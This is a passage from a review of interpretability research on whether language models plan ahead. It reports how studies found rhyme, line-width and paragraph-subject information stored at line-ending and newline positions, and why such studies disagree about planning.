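| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
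|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, but changing it there had almost no effect. These models seem to get the rhyme directly from the last word and not use the copy at the newline.

Partway through its layers, Gemma-3-27B switches from reading the rhyme at the last word to reading it at the newline. Replacing the last word's activation at a single layer worked well in the lower layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the newline's activation started to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this switch to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads copied from the last word to the newline, the new rhyme appeared 57 percent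 of the time.

These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, so they are imprecise. The pattern is more convincing because its two halves are consistent. If changing the last word above layer 30 no longer changes the rhyme, the rhyme information at later positions must come from somewhere else.

### Keeping a line to length

Where a line breaks in fixed-width text depends on the line width, which stays the same throughout the document, and the number of characters already on the line, which grows with every token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the two. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly.

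The character count is available at every token from the first layers on. The average activations for different counts lie along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation between them. Along a single straight direction, either the activations for high counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Even with the curve, probes trained to pick out the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

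The width is stored at the newline tokens, where features respond to the length of the line that has just ended. Attention heads called boundary heads then compare this width with the current count. If c_i is the vector for a count of i and w_k is the vector for a width of k, a head's attention score depends on

(W_Q c_i) · (W_K w_k)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the two sets of vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's matrices rotate them so that the similarity is close to 1 when k is slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the characters left.

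In one example, a line with a 50-character limit already had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Near the top of the network, the length of the next word and the number of characters left lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear rule can decide whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line by replacing its representation of the character count with the average activation for other counts. Removing the directions that represent the count raised the loss mainly where the next token was a newline.

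*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar test, in which removing character-count directions at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

This is strong evidence that the activations hold the constraint and that the model uses it. However, the model only has to look ahead one word, even though the width may have been available for several lines.

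### What a paragraph break holds

A topic is a less exact constraint than a rhyme or a width, but it can govern much more text. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the next paragraph they could recover from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break. One method copies these activations into a second run of the model that has no other context and lets it write. The other uses a linear map to turn them into a vector that a separate model can decode into text.

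They compared the results with what the model had actually written, and with baselines that received only the first few tokens of the real paragraph:

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject | Some specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 | 4% | |
| Activations, copied | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations, linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First 5 tokens | 0.50 | | 17% |
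| First 10 tokens | | 51% | |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The activations often reveal the subject but rarely the details. Recovering the subject is weak evidence of planning in this test, because consecutive paragraphs usually have related subjects. The linear map could have learned to predict the subject from the document's overall topic, and none of the baselines rules this out.

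A second experiment largely avoids the problem. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and copied the activations from tokens near the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, the text generated from these activations had a similarity to the second subject of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The prompt had named both subjects, so the model didn't have to invent the second one, but it seems to have retrieved that subject only when it was about to write about it.

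The results were weaker for whole documents. A linear map applied to the activations at the end of the prompt recovered an outline with an at least moderately similar subject 54 percent of the time, but only 24 percent of the outlines matched even in minimal detail.

### Why one position can be enough

The studies place constraints at only a few positions, while the character count has to be updated at every token:

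| Content | Model | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Gemma-3-27B | Last word, then newline | Handover around 30 of 62 |
| Rhyme | Gemma 2 9B | Last word and newline | Read mainly by heads in layers 30 and 31 of 42 |
| Rhyme | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Last word | All |
| Characters used so far | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Every token | From the first two |
| Line width | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Read by heads at several layers |
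| Next paragraph's subject | A 42-layer model | Paragraph break | Mostly 25–35 |

The key-value cache lets every later position read what the model stored at a newline. The model therefore needs to store a constraint only once if it doesn't change during the line, which leaves more room in the vectors at other positions.

The rhyme probes support this account. In the largest models, they did much better at the last word of the first line and the newline after it than at the words of the second line, so the rhyme isn't simply passed along from word to word. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to that last word and the newline throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the line. In four examples, replacing the output of these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of changing the rhyme.

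A line break is also easy to find, because an attention head can look for the most recent newline without having to identify which earlier word matters. The full length of the previous line is first known at the newline, so the model has to compute line width there or later. But the last word of a line already provides the rhyme, which may be why many models never come to depend on a copy of it at the newline.

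The drawback is that attention can't average out interference over many copies, so the stored signal has to be strong enough to read from one position. The layer where the model stores the constraint also matters. In Gemma-3-27B, changes at the newline work best at layer 33, which leaves later positions 29 layers to choose words that lead to the rhyme.

These constraints require little information. A choice among the ten rhymes that Maar and colleagues tested takes 3.3 bits, and a width between 1 and 150 takes at most 7.2 bits.

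### Why studies disagree about planning

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies look for different things. An exact word is much harder to predict than a rhyme or a subject, and ordinary text often leaves the next few words open. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared tasks by compressing groups of activations into a small set of codes and measuring how much the code for the prompt revealed about the codes for later outputs.

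In small models trained on an artificial grammar, this information dropped to about a fifth within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of numbered points, it stayed high. On short paths, the prompt's activations revealed more about the second intermediate point than the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about a second correct path, which the model didn't take, as about an incorrect path. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5. The measure can't show whether the model uses any of this information.

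Nainani and colleagues use a stricter definition of planning, which requires the model to use the feature that represents a later word. The feature must promote that specific word, and suppressing it must change the next token and the words in between, and remove the later word. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B doesn't plan the carrot couplet. It ends the line with "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" have an effect only just before that word.

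The same model does sometimes plan when it writes code. As it wrote a command to sort pairs by their second entry, one feature was already promoting the "1" that the model would need eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket early. Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 undecided. A model could fail this test and still prepare for later text, for example by spreading a plan over many features.

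Different methods also give different results on very similar models. Jacopin tried six ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B without dictionary features, and none worked. But Maar and colleagues succeeded using a simple average difference in models with as few as 1 billion weights. Failing to find a plan with one method and one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

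A successful intervention can also be misleading if it acts just before the rhyme. Jacopin raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46 percent by injecting a feature at the last token of the prompt, but the rhyme was the next word. In a corrected version, Jacopin reports that the same intervention has no effect at the newline. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a similar failure in small open models. Over 8,640 generated lines, a word injected at the newline nearly always appeared immediately instead of at the end of the line.

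Larger models seem to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that planning ability grew with size in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. In models that plan, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. However, even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Changing the newline redirects the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost eight times as large. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training accounts for such differences.
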